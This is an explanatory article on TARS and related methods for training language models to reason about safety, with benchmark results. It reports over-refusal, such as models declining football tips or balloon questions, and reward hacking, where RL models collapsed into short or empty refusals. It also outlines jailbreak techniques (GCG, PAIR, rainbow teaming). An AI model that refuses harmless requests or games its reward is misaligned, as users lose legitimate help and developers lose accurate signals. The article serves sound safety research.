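# TARS: training language models to reason about safety with reinforcement learning

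## How language models are taught to reason about safety

Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety (TARS) is a method for training a language model to reason through a request in writing before deciding whether to help. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a way to make a small model refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that look harmful. TARS belongs to a group of methods that appeared from late 2024 onwards, after developers had built "reasoning models", which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Those models did well at mathematics and code, and several research groups asked whether reasoning in writing before answering could also make a model safer.

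### Two ways to get a refusal wrong

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with theft, violence and other harms, but this training tends to make the models wary of harmless requests too. A cautious model may hedge or decline when someone who wants coaching asks "How do I shoot a goal in football?" *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives an example of a response between refusing and helping, in which the model apologises for having no physical abilities and then offers the tips.

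Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite for over-refusal, attributes it to models reacting to words that are common in dangerous requests and missing what the sentence means. For example, one version of Meta's Llama 2 would not explain how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that the question was "not meaningful".

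The opposite error is to help with something harmful. Users can cause this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a safety-trained model give help it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks present the request as part of a story or role-play. Others are generated by software. For example, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target model complies, and GCG uses access to the target's internals to search for a string of characters that makes it answer.

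Researchers measure the two errors with two rates. Defence success rate is the share of attacked harmful requests for which the model gives no harmful answer (many papers report the complement, attack success rate). For TARS, the requests come from *HarmBench* (2024), which was created as a common standard because earlier tests of attacks were hard to compare. It has 400 harmful behaviours and a classifier that labels the answers, and Kim and colleagues average the result over four kinds of attack. Compliance rate is the share of harmless requests the model answers instead of refusing, which they measure on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Either rate is easy to maximise on its own. A model that refuses everything has a perfect defence success rate but a compliance rate of zero, so it is more useful to compare models on both rates together, which shows the safety-refusal trade-off.

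### Training methods, and why reasoning alone does not help

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, enclosed in "think" tags, and then an answer. Three kinds of training can shape both. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example outputs. Preference training, most often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of outputs and makes the better one in each pair more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own outputs, a scoring program rates them, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. RL does not require anyone to write example traces, but what the model learns depends on the scoring program.

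Long reasoning does not by itself make a model safe. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with the Llama model it was built from. On 350 selected pairs of answers, a GPT-4o judge rated the original Llama's answer safer in 45.7% of cases and the reasoning model's in 32.3%. DeepSeek's models were safer when forced to leave the reasoning trace empty than when they reasoned as usual. Forcing them to reason for much longer also made them safer, perhaps because a long trace leaves room to catch a mistake. On one set of jailbreaks, 6.5% of outputs combined a safe trace with an unsafe answer.

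Reasoning helps only if a model has learned what to reason about. The methods below differ in where they get their standard of safety and in what the training rewards.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI wrote down its safety standard and taught it to the model. Most later methods use parts of this approach or were developed in response to it. *Deliberative alignment*, published on 20 December 2024, describes how OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models. It attributes jailbreaks and over-refusal to two features of earlier safety training. Models had to respond immediately, even to borderline requests, and they had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples. According to OpenAI, this is true of both reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which an AI system supplies the feedback. Developers use written rules to produce the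 labels, but the model never sees those rules during training.

Deliberative alignment begins with a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each training prompt, OpenAI puts the policy for the prompt's safety category in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The model then writes a reasoning trace that refers to the policy and an answer that follows it. A judge model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI drops the poor ones. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. Because the model now has to reason about a policy that is no longer in its prompt, it has to learn the policy's content as well as the habit of consulting it.

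In the RL stage that follows, the model responds to prompts, the judge scores the responses while consulting the policy, and training favours the responses that score well. No person writes or labels an answer at any point. In the full paper, Guan and colleagues report ablations, experiments that remove parts of the training, and conclude that the imitation stage gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about the rules, which RL then refines.

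In OpenAI's worked example of the intended behaviour, a user asks for a payment method that police cannot trace, encodes the request in a letter-substitution cipher, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning trace, o1 decodes the text, notes that the user wants to avoid the police, recalls the policy on facilitating wrongdoing, and decides to refuse.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered deliberative alignment good work for the narrow purpose of getting a model to follow a content policy. But he pointed out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were essentially designed for models that do not reason this way, and he expected attackers to adapt. He also doubted that the method would scale into a general alignment strategy, because a model that starts with the wrong aims only gets better at pursuing them.

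Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's training because the data are private, so Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, built a version from open models. Seven reasoning models, acting as teachers, were given safety policies and wrote reasoning traces. Six ordinary models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters learned from the teachers by SFT and then by RL. A larger and safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Weak teachers also harmed students' general performance. The 14-billion-parameter student lost 48–57% of its performance on general tests when a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher wrote its traces.

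Some unsafe behaviour also survived from the original models, even after RL. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight answers to each harmful prompt and found that, in a good share of the cases where a student had failed, more than half of its answers were safe, so whether a user got a harmful reply was partly luck. On the unsafe answers, the student's internal state stayed closer to that of the model before safety training. Choosing the answer least like the old model's, out of eight, cut successful attacks by 28–35% on average across three benchmarks after SFT, and by 22–48% after RL. After SFT, this method also lowered scores by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test, more than the "minimal" loss described in the paper's abstract.

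It is unclear how much of this applies to o1, because o1 learned from its own traces, while these students learned from another model's. It is relevant to TARS, though, because Kim and colleagues start from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the six students, and also begin by training it on another model's traces.

### Imitating curated traces

Academic groups mostly kept OpenAI's imitation stage and left out the RL. SafeChain, released in February 2025, was the first safety dataset in the long-reasoning style. It has about 40,000 examples, and its traces do not cite any written policy.

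In *STAR-1*, first released in April 2025, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) returned to using written safety policies. They wrote eight, one for each category of harm, drawing on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They then gave DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, about 41,000 harmful requests to reason about, each with the matching policy. GPT-4o scored each result out of ten for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Of these, 2,368 scored ten on all three, and Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 for SFT, keeping the categories and sources varied. They attribute the dataset's effect to the policy-based reasoning and strict filtering, and describe the effect of SafeChain's much larger dataset as limited.

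The same month, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported in *RealSafe-R1* that DeepSeek-R1, when given a written policy, sometimes avoided the stricter rules by classifying a dangerous request under a more lenient category. So they picked requests that were plainly unacceptable, instructed R1 to refuse whenever it noticed a clear risk, and kept the 15,000 outputs that ended in an explicit refusal. The standard for refusal was therefore R1's own judgment of risk, plus that one instruction.

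All of those training prompts are harmful, and training on them made the models comply less often with safe prompts. Full compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 90.8% to 56.8% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 78.4% to 18.4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues call the rise in refusals "slight", but that is hard to accept for the small models, which are the size TARS works with.

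### Changing what the model writes before it answers

Other methods prescribe the form of the trace. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, have the model grade itself as it goes along: each step of the trace ends with a tag that marks it as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. A DeepSeek reasoning model supplies the traces, and a guardrail model (a separate classifier for unsafe text) supplies most of the tags, so the standard of safety is largely the guardrail's. Training combines ordinary imitation with an extra loss on the tags:

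$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\log P(t^{+}) - \log P(t^{-})\big)$$

Here P(t⁺) is the probability the model gives to the correct tag, P(t⁻) is the probability it gives to the opposite tag, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct tag becomes more probable relative to the opposite one. This is much like preference training, applied to a single token at the end of each step.

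A disguised harmful request can fool a model that inspects only the request. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reason in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* that the harm is easier to spot in the reply. Their method, ReSA, first released in September 2025, has the model summarise its intended answer in its reasoning trace, check the summary against safety policies, and only then reply or refuse. To get drafts of harmful answers for the training set, they had to use a model without safety training. The set has about 80,000 examples, more than half of which are harmless, including many that copy the structure of a jailbreak without the bad intent.

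The basic version of ReSA uses SFT, but an RL version scores the draft and the final answer separately. This separate score for the reasoning is a process reward; an outcome reward gives the whole output one score. Separate scoring matters for ReSA because the draft can contain harmful material, which remains in the trace even though the user does not see it. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) keeps only the checking half of the idea, teaching models to judge their own sampled answers against a specification before any RL begins.

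In *STAR-S* (January 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues train a model to reason about safety without traces from an outside teacher. They argue that nobody knows in advance what good safety reasoning looks like, so a model should generate its own and learn from what works. They give the model five safety rules based on OpenAI's and some general rules on helpfulness, because safety rules alone made it refuse too much. They also start many of its traces with a fragment of reasoning that was heading towards a harmful answer, and the model has to recover. If it fails, it gets a hint that the request is harmful and tries again. A classifier keeps the outputs that refuse harmful requests or answer harmless ones. The researchers then train the original model on these outputs by SFT, and the improved model generates the data for the next round.

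### The gap TARS set out to fill

Several of these methods existed by mid-2025, but it was difficult to tell which parts of them mattered because they used different prompts, teachers and base models. Most of the open methods relied on SFT, and OpenAI, which had used RL, had disclosed little about how. Kim and colleagues wrote that there was "little systematic study on recipes or best practices" for training models to reason about safety. They wanted to know how to choose the training data, whether to use SFT, RL or both, and whether RL would simply teach a model to refuse every prompt. A model trained only on harmful prompts and rewarded only for safety can get the highest score by refusing everything.

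Taeyoun Kim, Fahim Tajwar, Aditi Raghunathan and Aviral Kumar, all of Carnegie Mellon University, published the TARS paper in July 2025 and presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. They also released their code and model. Their recipe combines light SFT with RL on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, with a different reward for each type. An automatic moderation service sets the standard of safety by scoring the model's answers to harmful prompts. There is no written policy, so the model has to learn on its own what kind of reasoning leads to a good score.

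Later papers have also used RL to teach models to reason about safety. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compares RL with SFT on the STAR-1, SafeChain and Reasoning-to-Defend data. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), like TARS, rewards safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones.

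## The TARS recipe, stage by stage

TARS starts from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba that answers without writing a reasoning trace. Kim and colleagues turn it into a reasoning model in three stages. They first train it briefly with SFT to write traces, then assemble a set of prompts, and finally train the model on those prompts with RL.

### Stage 1: light training on DeepSeek-R1's traces

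The SFT data come from 1,000 harmful prompts in three public datasets: 400 from WildJailbreak, 300 from Aegis 2.0 and 300 from SafeEdit. One prompt is a request to learn how to steal people's wallets. DeepSeek-R1 wrote four traces and answers for each prompt, and about 3,600 examples remained after the researchers removed outputs with empty traces. The traces only had to show the model what reasoning about a risky request looks like, and they did not have to be safe. RL would later reinforce the reasoning that worked. For STAR-1, by contrast, Wang and colleagues had kept only top-scoring traces.

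The training is deliberately light, with three passes through the examples (epochs) and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. The resulting model rambles and sometimes makes mistakes. When asked in a test what interest rate would maximise profit on payday loans without breaking the law, it put the legal maximum at 36%, then reasoned that the lender should charge slightly more, perhaps 38% or 39%.

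Kim and colleagues accept this looseness because RL can only reinforce outputs that the model already produces. If a model writes nearly the same thing every time it sees a prompt, the scores will be nearly the same too, and RL will have no clearly better output to reinforce. They tested this idea by running the same RL from two other versions of the SFT model, and both did worse than the original, which used an intermediate setting. The heavier version, trained for six epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, overfitted, and its error on held-out examples rose during training. After RL it refused more harmless requests, and changing the mix of prompts produced a narrower range of trade-offs. The other version's learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ was too low, and its trade-off after RL was slightly worse than the heavier version's.

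Kim and colleagues attribute its success to diversity. As evidence, they had each SFT model write eight answers to every harmless prompt in the RL set, and scored the answers with the reward model that RL would use. The last column below shows the difference between the two scores.

| SFT setting | Average of 8 | Best of 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8931 | 0.9470 | 0.0539 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, three epochs (TARS) | 0.9118 | 0.9496 | 0.0378 |
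| 1 × 10⁻⁴, six epochs | 0.8486 | 0.9122 | 0.0636 |

The TARS setting has the highest best-of-8 score, which the paper interprets as a sign of diversity. But that setting also has the highest average score, and a model can get a high best score by writing either varied answers or good ones. The gap between best and average is a more direct sign of variety, and it is smallest for the TARS setting. This measure is imperfect because scores cannot exceed 1, so a better model has less room above its average. Even so, the results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that heavy training on only harmful prompts made the model less helpful, which gave RL a worse starting point.

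Studies of mathematics and code provide better evidence for diversity, because in them heavier SFT raised scores before RL. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared a moderately trained model with an over-trained one on a mathematics test. The over-trained model scored slightly higher with a single attempt (15.8, compared with 15.2) but gained less from extra attempts (11.2 points, compared with 15.3). Its token entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was also lower (0.024, compared with 0.184). *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) likewise found that repeating fewer examples for more epochs, or raising the learning rate, can improve scores after SFT, but that these improvements do not reliably predict gains from RL.

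Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, followed the effect through RL. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with between 1 and 5.8 epochs of SFT. The longest training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 15.1% to 18.7%. After GRPO, the RL method that TARS also uses, the order reversed. The lightly trained model's rate of solving a problem within ten attempts peaked at 80.6%, compared with 48.1% for the heavily trained one. Versions of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model showed no reversal and all finished close together. Aphale and Liu attribute this to the DeepSeek model's higher initial success rate, which meant its attempts still included both successes and failures.

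So the general advice to keep SFT light has support, at least for some models. For TARS, the comparison is good evidence for the chosen setting, but only weak evidence that it works because of diversity. Kim and Kumar, who both worked on TARS, still rely on that explanation in their next project, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), which starts from the same SFT model "due to its exploratory behavior".

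### Stage 2: mixing harmful and harmless prompts

Each RL run uses 2,000 prompts, with no example answers. The mixing ratio, λ, is the share of these prompts that are harmful. Kim and colleagues trained models at five values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9.

The harmful prompts come from a pool of 2,000: 800 from WildJailbreak, 400 from Aegis 2.0, and 800 that the researchers made by attacking their own SFT model. None of them appear in stage 1. The 800 attack prompts concentrate training on requests that the SFT model handled badly. The researchers made them with rainbow teaming, a method that fills in a grid of jailbreaks, with ten risks (such as fraud, terrorism and self-harm) on one side and twelve styles (such as slang, role play, misspellings and computer code) on the other. An attacking model keeps rewriting the prompt in each cell to make it more effective. One of the resulting prompts asks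 in mock-Cockney for a plan to cause chaos in a crowded car park. Each run of 1,000 steps gives 120 prompts, one per cell, and the researchers repeated the process until they had 800.

Half of the harmless prompts are ordinary instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset, such as a question about what souvenirs to buy at local markets. The other half are ambiguous prompts, which a model is likely to mistake for harmful ones. They come from the easier part of OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal whose creators used language models to rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still sound toxic. One of these ambiguous prompts asks for a tutorial on making a parody account of a public figure that nobody could mistake for the real person.

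At λ = 0.3, 30% of the 2,000 prompts are harmful, which is 600. The remaining 1,400 divide equally into 700 from UltraFeedback and 700 from OR-Bench. The same rule gives the other mixes:

| λ | Harmful | UltraFeedback | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 900 | 900 |
| 0.3 | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 1,400 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 1,800 | 100 | 100 |

TARS includes harmless prompts because training on harmful prompts alone failed. A harmful prompt has countless safe answers, many of which take no thought, whereas a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer that the model has to work out. If a user asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, the model can earn the full safety reward by apologising, remarking that cocktails are sweet, or returning a blank. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the outputs became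 much shorter. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

The damage carried over to harmless requests. When Kim and colleagues asked one of these models how to shoot a goal in football, its reasoning trace included the concern that an answer might teach the user to injure another player. The trace also covered the possibility that the user meant a video game, but still classed instructions as risky. The reply gave no advice on shooting and invited the user to ask about football techniques, although the question was already about one. A TARS model trained at λ = 0.5 reasoned for longer and gave a full answer on stance, timing and follow-through, although its advice to aim for the top of the crossbar was poor.

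According to Kim and colleagues, a model trained only on harmful prompts reverts to the shortest kind of reasoning it saw during SFT, so they removed the empty traces in stage 1. When they left some in, RL produced a model that left its reasoning empty and refused the football question in one sentence. The safety reward doesn't discourage this, because a trace adds nothing to the score of an answer that is already safe, and a longer trace presumably gives the model more chances to reach an unsafe answer.

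A refusal that earns full marks on a harmful prompt should earn a low score on a harmless one. The model has to work out from the wording which kind of prompt it has received, and the ambiguous prompts make it harder to do this from alarming words alone.

### Stage 3: the reward and the update

The training program chooses between the safety reward and the helpfulness reward according to the dataset that each prompt came from.

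For a harmful prompt, the moderation service, OpenAI's Moderation API, gives the model's answer a score between 0 and 1 in each of several categories, such as harassment, hate and violence. Higher scores mean more harm. The safety reward depends only on the highest of these scores, m:

$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{if } m \ge 0.1 \end{cases}$$

For a harmless prompt, the reward comes from GRM, an open-source model that scores how good an answer is as a response to its prompt. GRM's score can be any number, positive or negative, so a sigmoid function, σ, squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

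$$r_n = \sigma(\mathrm{GRM}(x, y))$$

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. A GRM score of 0 becomes a reward of 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12.

The last part is a format check, r_f, which equals 1 if the output contains an opening and a closing "think" tag in the right order, and 0 if it does not. The total reward is a product:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_f \cdot \begin{cases} r_s, & \text{for harmful prompts} \\ r_n, & \text{for harmless prompts} \end{cases}$$

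Suppose the model writes three outputs for a harmful prompt. The first answer's highest harm score is 0.04, which is below the threshold, so it gets a reward of 1. The second answer's highest score is 0.40, so it gets 0.60. The third output contains a safe refusal but no closing tag, so it gets 0 because the rest of the reward is multiplied by the format score, which is 0.

Apart from the tags, the reward takes no account of the reasoning. Neither the Moderation API nor GRM receives the trace. A careful trace, a careless one and an empty one all earn the same if the answers after them are the same. The reward therefore encourages good reasoning only so far as good reasoning leads to better answers. (Kim and Kumar later gave the trace its own process reward.)

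GRPO turns these rewards into changes in the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for training on mathematics problems. Older methods train a second model to predict how well the first should do on each prompt. GRPO instead has the model write a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's average as the standard of comparison, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. TARS uses groups of eight. Each output receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

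$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and outputs with negative ones less likely. Suppose six of the eight outputs earn 1, a partly harmful one earns 0.60 and one earns 0. The average is 0.825 and the standard deviation is about 0.338, so the advantages are about +0.52 for each of the six good outputs, −0.67 for the partly harmful one and −2.44 for the last. These figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for GRPO in general. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance would give +0.48, −0.62 and −2.28.

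When GRPO gives one reward to a whole output, every token in that output gets the same advantage. If the answer scores well, training makes the reasoning before it more likely, whether or not that reasoning contributed to the score.

If all eight outputs earn a reward of 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This will happen more often on harmful prompts as the model gets better at refusing them. GRM's scores vary continuously, so eight answers to a harmless prompt will almost never tie. Much of the learning late in training therefore probably comes from harmless prompts.

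Dividing by the standard deviation also means that small differences in reward can have large effects. If seven outputs earn 1 and the eighth earns less, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it earned 0.9 or 0. The 0.1 threshold may be useful partly because it limits this effect. Without it, eight safe refusals with harm scores between 0.01 and 0.03 would get advantages as large as those in the worked example, and the model would be learning from noise in the moderation service. Kim and colleagues explain the threshold only briefly, saying that it gives the model more freedom to explore.

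The RL stage runs for three epochs, with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and outputs of up to 4,096 tokens. In each epoch, the model writes eight outputs for each of 2,000 prompts, which makes about 48,000 outputs over the three epochs. Training penalizes the model for moving away from the SFT model, but the penalty's weight is only 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Each model took 5 to 10 hours to train on four Nvidia A6000 graphics cards, which is within reach of many university groups. When people use the finished model, the software adds the opening "think" tag to the end of the prompt so that the model always reasons first.

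### How much the harmless prompts and separate rewards contribute

Kim and colleagues tried two remedies for reward hacking. One was to add harmless prompts. The other was to score the answers to harmful prompts with GRM as well, so that a single general reward covered both safety and helpfulness. A general reward can give a thoughtful refusal a higher score than a blank one, which the safety reward cannot do. They also combined the two remedies, using GRM for every prompt in an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

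On a plot of defence success rate against compliance rate, models from all three approaches lay on or near the same curve, so the separate rewards did not clearly increase compliance at a given level of safety. They did let the researchers move further along the curve by changing λ, and in particular make a model safer but more likely to refuse. Parts of the paper describe this trade-off as "better", but Kim and colleagues describe it more accurately on their project page as "wider". The wider range is useful to a developer who wants to choose how cautious a model should be, but it also means that the split reward is less essential to TARS than its place among the three main ingredients suggests.

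Raising the share of harmless prompts also made the models' outputs and reasoning traces longer, which fits the claim that harmless prompts keep the model reasoning. However, length is only a rough guide to reasoning quality, and a helpfulness reward may favour longer answers anyway.

The ambiguous prompts made a clearer difference. Kim and colleagues found that including them, rather than leaving them out, raised compliance and kept safety about the same for models trained at λ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, even though the mix at 0.9 contains only 100 ambiguous prompts. XSTest's prompts differ from those in OR-Bench, so the models had not just memorised the test questions.

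In 2026, Kim and Kumar kept the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts but took only 10% of the harmless ones from OR-Bench, down from half. They also stopped relying on a general reward model alone to discourage refusals. Their helpfulness reward averages a newer reward model's score with GPT-5-mini's judgment of whether the answer is a refusal.

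## Measured results on refusals and jailbreaks

### The attacks and the scoring

Kim and colleagues used four kinds of jailbreak on HarmBench's harmful requests. GCG and AutoDAN are white-box attacks, which need access to the model's internals. GCG searches for a string of characters, while AutoDAN repeatedly makes small changes to readable prompts and keeps the versions that work best. PAIR and PAP are black-box attacks, which work without that access. PAIR has a second model rewrite the request, and PAP phrases it using persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority. All except PAP adapt to the model under attack.

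For compliance, an automatic grader decided which of XSTest's safe prompts a model had refused.

The graders evaluated only the text after the closing "think" tag, or the whole output if the tag was missing. This rule applied to every model, but it matters most under GCG, which often stopped TARS from producing the tag.

### TARS against other training methods

Kim and colleagues trained three alternatives on the same prompts, with about the same amount of computation and at the same five mixing ratios:

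- **SFT.** After the first light stage, the model trained further on eight DeepSeek-R1 outputs per prompt, to match the eight outputs that TARS writes per prompt during RL.
- **DPO.** The researchers ranked eight responses per prompt with TARS's reward and formed four pairs of better and worse responses. They used a variant of DPO that also trains the model to imitate the better one.
- **RL without reasoning.** The model had the same rewards as TARS, but there were no reasoning traces in either the SFT stage or the RL stage.

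TARS, which combines RL with reasoning, had the best trade-off between safety and compliance at every mixing ratio. The paper plots these results without listing the values, so its lead is hard to quantify. RL without reasoning came second, ahead of SFT with reasoning, so in this comparison switching from SFT to RL helped more than adding reasoning traces did.

The light SFT stage made the original Qwen model slightly safer and much less likely to refuse. RL then made it safer still, but reversed some of the gain in helpfulness. Raising the share of harmful prompts made the RL models safer, but had little effect on the SFT and DPO models. Kim and colleagues say that SFT overfitted to its training prompts.

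One possible explanation is that the SFT model was copying bad examples, since DeepSeek-R1 does not always answer harmful prompts safely. To test this, the researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt and kept the eight that scored best on TARS's reward. They also tried SFT on the harmful prompts from stage 1, for twice as many epochs. Neither version reached a high defence success rate. All these runs used learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁴ or 3 × 10⁻⁴, three to ten times the rate in TARS's SFT stage. Kim and colleagues observe that the SFT results depended more on the learning rate than on the examples or the amount of compute, so a lower learning rate might have closed some of the gap.

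Safety training can also damage a model's other abilities. The researchers tested the models trained at λ = 0.5 for this on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a broad knowledge test (MMLU-Pro). TARS did better than SFT and DPO. It also scored higher than the original Qwen model on GPQA and MATH-500, but slightly lower on MMLU-Pro. None of the models scored highly, which is unsurprising for models of this size with no training in mathematics or science.

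### Larger models and circuit breakers

Kim and colleagues also compared their 1.5-billion-parameter TARS model with models released by other developers. TARS had a better trade-off than two of Meta's chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

The closest competitor was circuit breakers, a defence that Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. It changes a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, whereas most safety training teaches a model to write refusals. Training pushes the activations on harmful text away from those of the original model, so that a harmful answer becomes incoherent as the model starts to write it. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, training also keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original ones.

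The harmless data used to train the released circuit-breaker models included XSTest, which Kim and colleagues use to measure compliance. They therefore retrained both models without it, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The Llama version lost a little compliance and finished slightly behind TARS. The Mistral version lost a lot because it had learned to produce gibberish as a defence.

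The researchers also tested the original releases on 500 harmless English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and TARS again did better than both. On their project page, Kim and colleagues call the retrained Llama version "comparable to TARS", which is a fairer summary than the paper's statement that TARS outperforms circuit breakers.

Matching a defence built on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters is still a good result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But a small model may fail to carry out a harmful request competently, and HarmBench's classifier may then count that failure as a successful defence. The models also differ in their original training, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the recipe than the one between training methods.

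### How GCG and PAIR affected the reasoning

RL without reasoning was safer than SFT with reasoning on average over the four attacks. The same was true under PAIR, but under GCG, SFT with reasoning was safer.

The likely reason is that Kim and colleagues aimed GCG at the start of the reasoning trace, trying to make the model begin a harmful answer right after the opening tag. Targeting the final answer would have taken too much computation, because GCG would have to search through a trace that can run to more than 1,000 tokens. If a model without reasoning starts to comply, the user gets that answer, but a reasoning model can still close its trace and write a second one. TARS sometimes did this, giving a harmful first answer and a safe second one. In other cases it began to comply and then switched to a refusal, or kept reasoning without ever closing the tag.

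For the models trained at λ = 0.5, the researchers counted how often each model closed its reasoning and how often the answer was then safe:

| Attack | Model | Closed its reasoning | Safe when closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | TARS | 68.65% | 92.79% |
| GCG | SFT | 91.85% | 82.73% |
| PAIR | TARS | 99.89% | 94.45% |
| PAIR | SFT | 94.79% | 72.97% |

When the closing tag was missing, 83.82% of TARS's outputs and 78.90% of SFT's were safe. The paper gives these figures in its discussion of GCG but does not label them by attack. They almost certainly do not come from PAIR, because only 0.11% of TARS's outputs under that attack lacked a closing tag.

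Weighting each rate by how often it applied gives an overall defence success rate under GCG:

$$\text{TARS: } 0.6865 \times 92.79 + 0.3135 \times 83.82 \approx 90.0\%$$

$$\text{SFT: } 0.9185 \times 82.73 + 0.0815 \times 78.90 \approx 82.4\%$$

These totals are calculated from the published percentages and do not appear in the paper. By this measure, TARS led by about 8 points under GCG, even though GCG broke its format far more often. Under PAIR, it led by about 21 points among outputs with a closing tag.

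The GCG result probably overstates the protection, because the graders ignore everything before the closing tag. An output with a harmful first answer and a safe second one therefore counts as safe, but anyone who can run GCG on a model has its weights and can read the trace as well as the answer.

GCG was also poorly suited to a reasoning model. Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead target the opening of a plausible reasoning trace that leads to a harmful answer, or use more computation. They expect stronger attacks to hurt the SFT model and the model without reasoning too, but did not test this.

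Every attack was a single message, so TARS was not tested against multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and escalates over a conversation. Every test also used the model's chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message. *DeShortcut-Align* reports that safety-trained reasoning models became less safe on the same requests when this formatting was removed. Users who run an open model themselves can easily remove the template.

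More elaborate jailbreaks may also be harder to resist. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model about the size of the TARS model, on jailbreaks at three levels of complexity. The attacks succeeded 9% of the time at the lowest level and 58% at the highest. Even in successful refusals, the share of the reasoning trace devoted to safety fell from 55.1% to 24.8% as complexity rose. Wei and colleagues name TARS among the methods that leave this problem open. Their experiment did not use TARS training, so it does not show that TARS models have this weakness, but an average over HarmBench attacks could easily miss it if they do.

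### The SAVeR² retest

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an outside test of the TARS recipe on three Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek had already trained these models to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, whereas Kim and colleagues had started from a chat model that did not reason. Sun and colleagues compared TARS with their own method, SAVeR², so they had an interest in the outcome.

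SAVeR² also uses a short SFT stage followed by GRPO, but it rewards the reasoning directly. GPT-4o scores whether the trace identifies the risk, whether the whole output is free of harmful content, whether the answer agrees with the trace, and whether a refusal includes useful advice. The method also trains on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and adjusts the safety updates to protect those abilities:

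$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Here g_s and g_r are the gradients for safety and for general reasoning, which set how each kind of training would change the model's weights. If their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is zero or positive, the two are compatible and the safety gradient stays the same. If it is negative, they conflict, and the formula removes the part of the safety gradient that works against reasoning.

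The table gives the average safety and capability scores. Plain GRPO is RL with a single reward for whether the response is safe, and STAR-1 is SFT on 1,000 strictly filtered examples.

| Method | Safety, 1.5B | Safety, 7B | Safety, 14B | Capability, 1.5B | Capability, 7B | Capability, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 30.98 | 44.03 | 60.80 | 45.94 | 65.50 | 73.35 |
| TARS | 78.16 | 73.04 | 84.43 | 46.04 | 63.49 | 72.58 |
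| Plain GRPO | 79.16 | 78.65 | 82.07 | 44.21 | 61.75 | 72.49 |
| STAR-1 | 78.23 | 82.77 | 87.22 | 43.45 | 61.46 | 68.70 |
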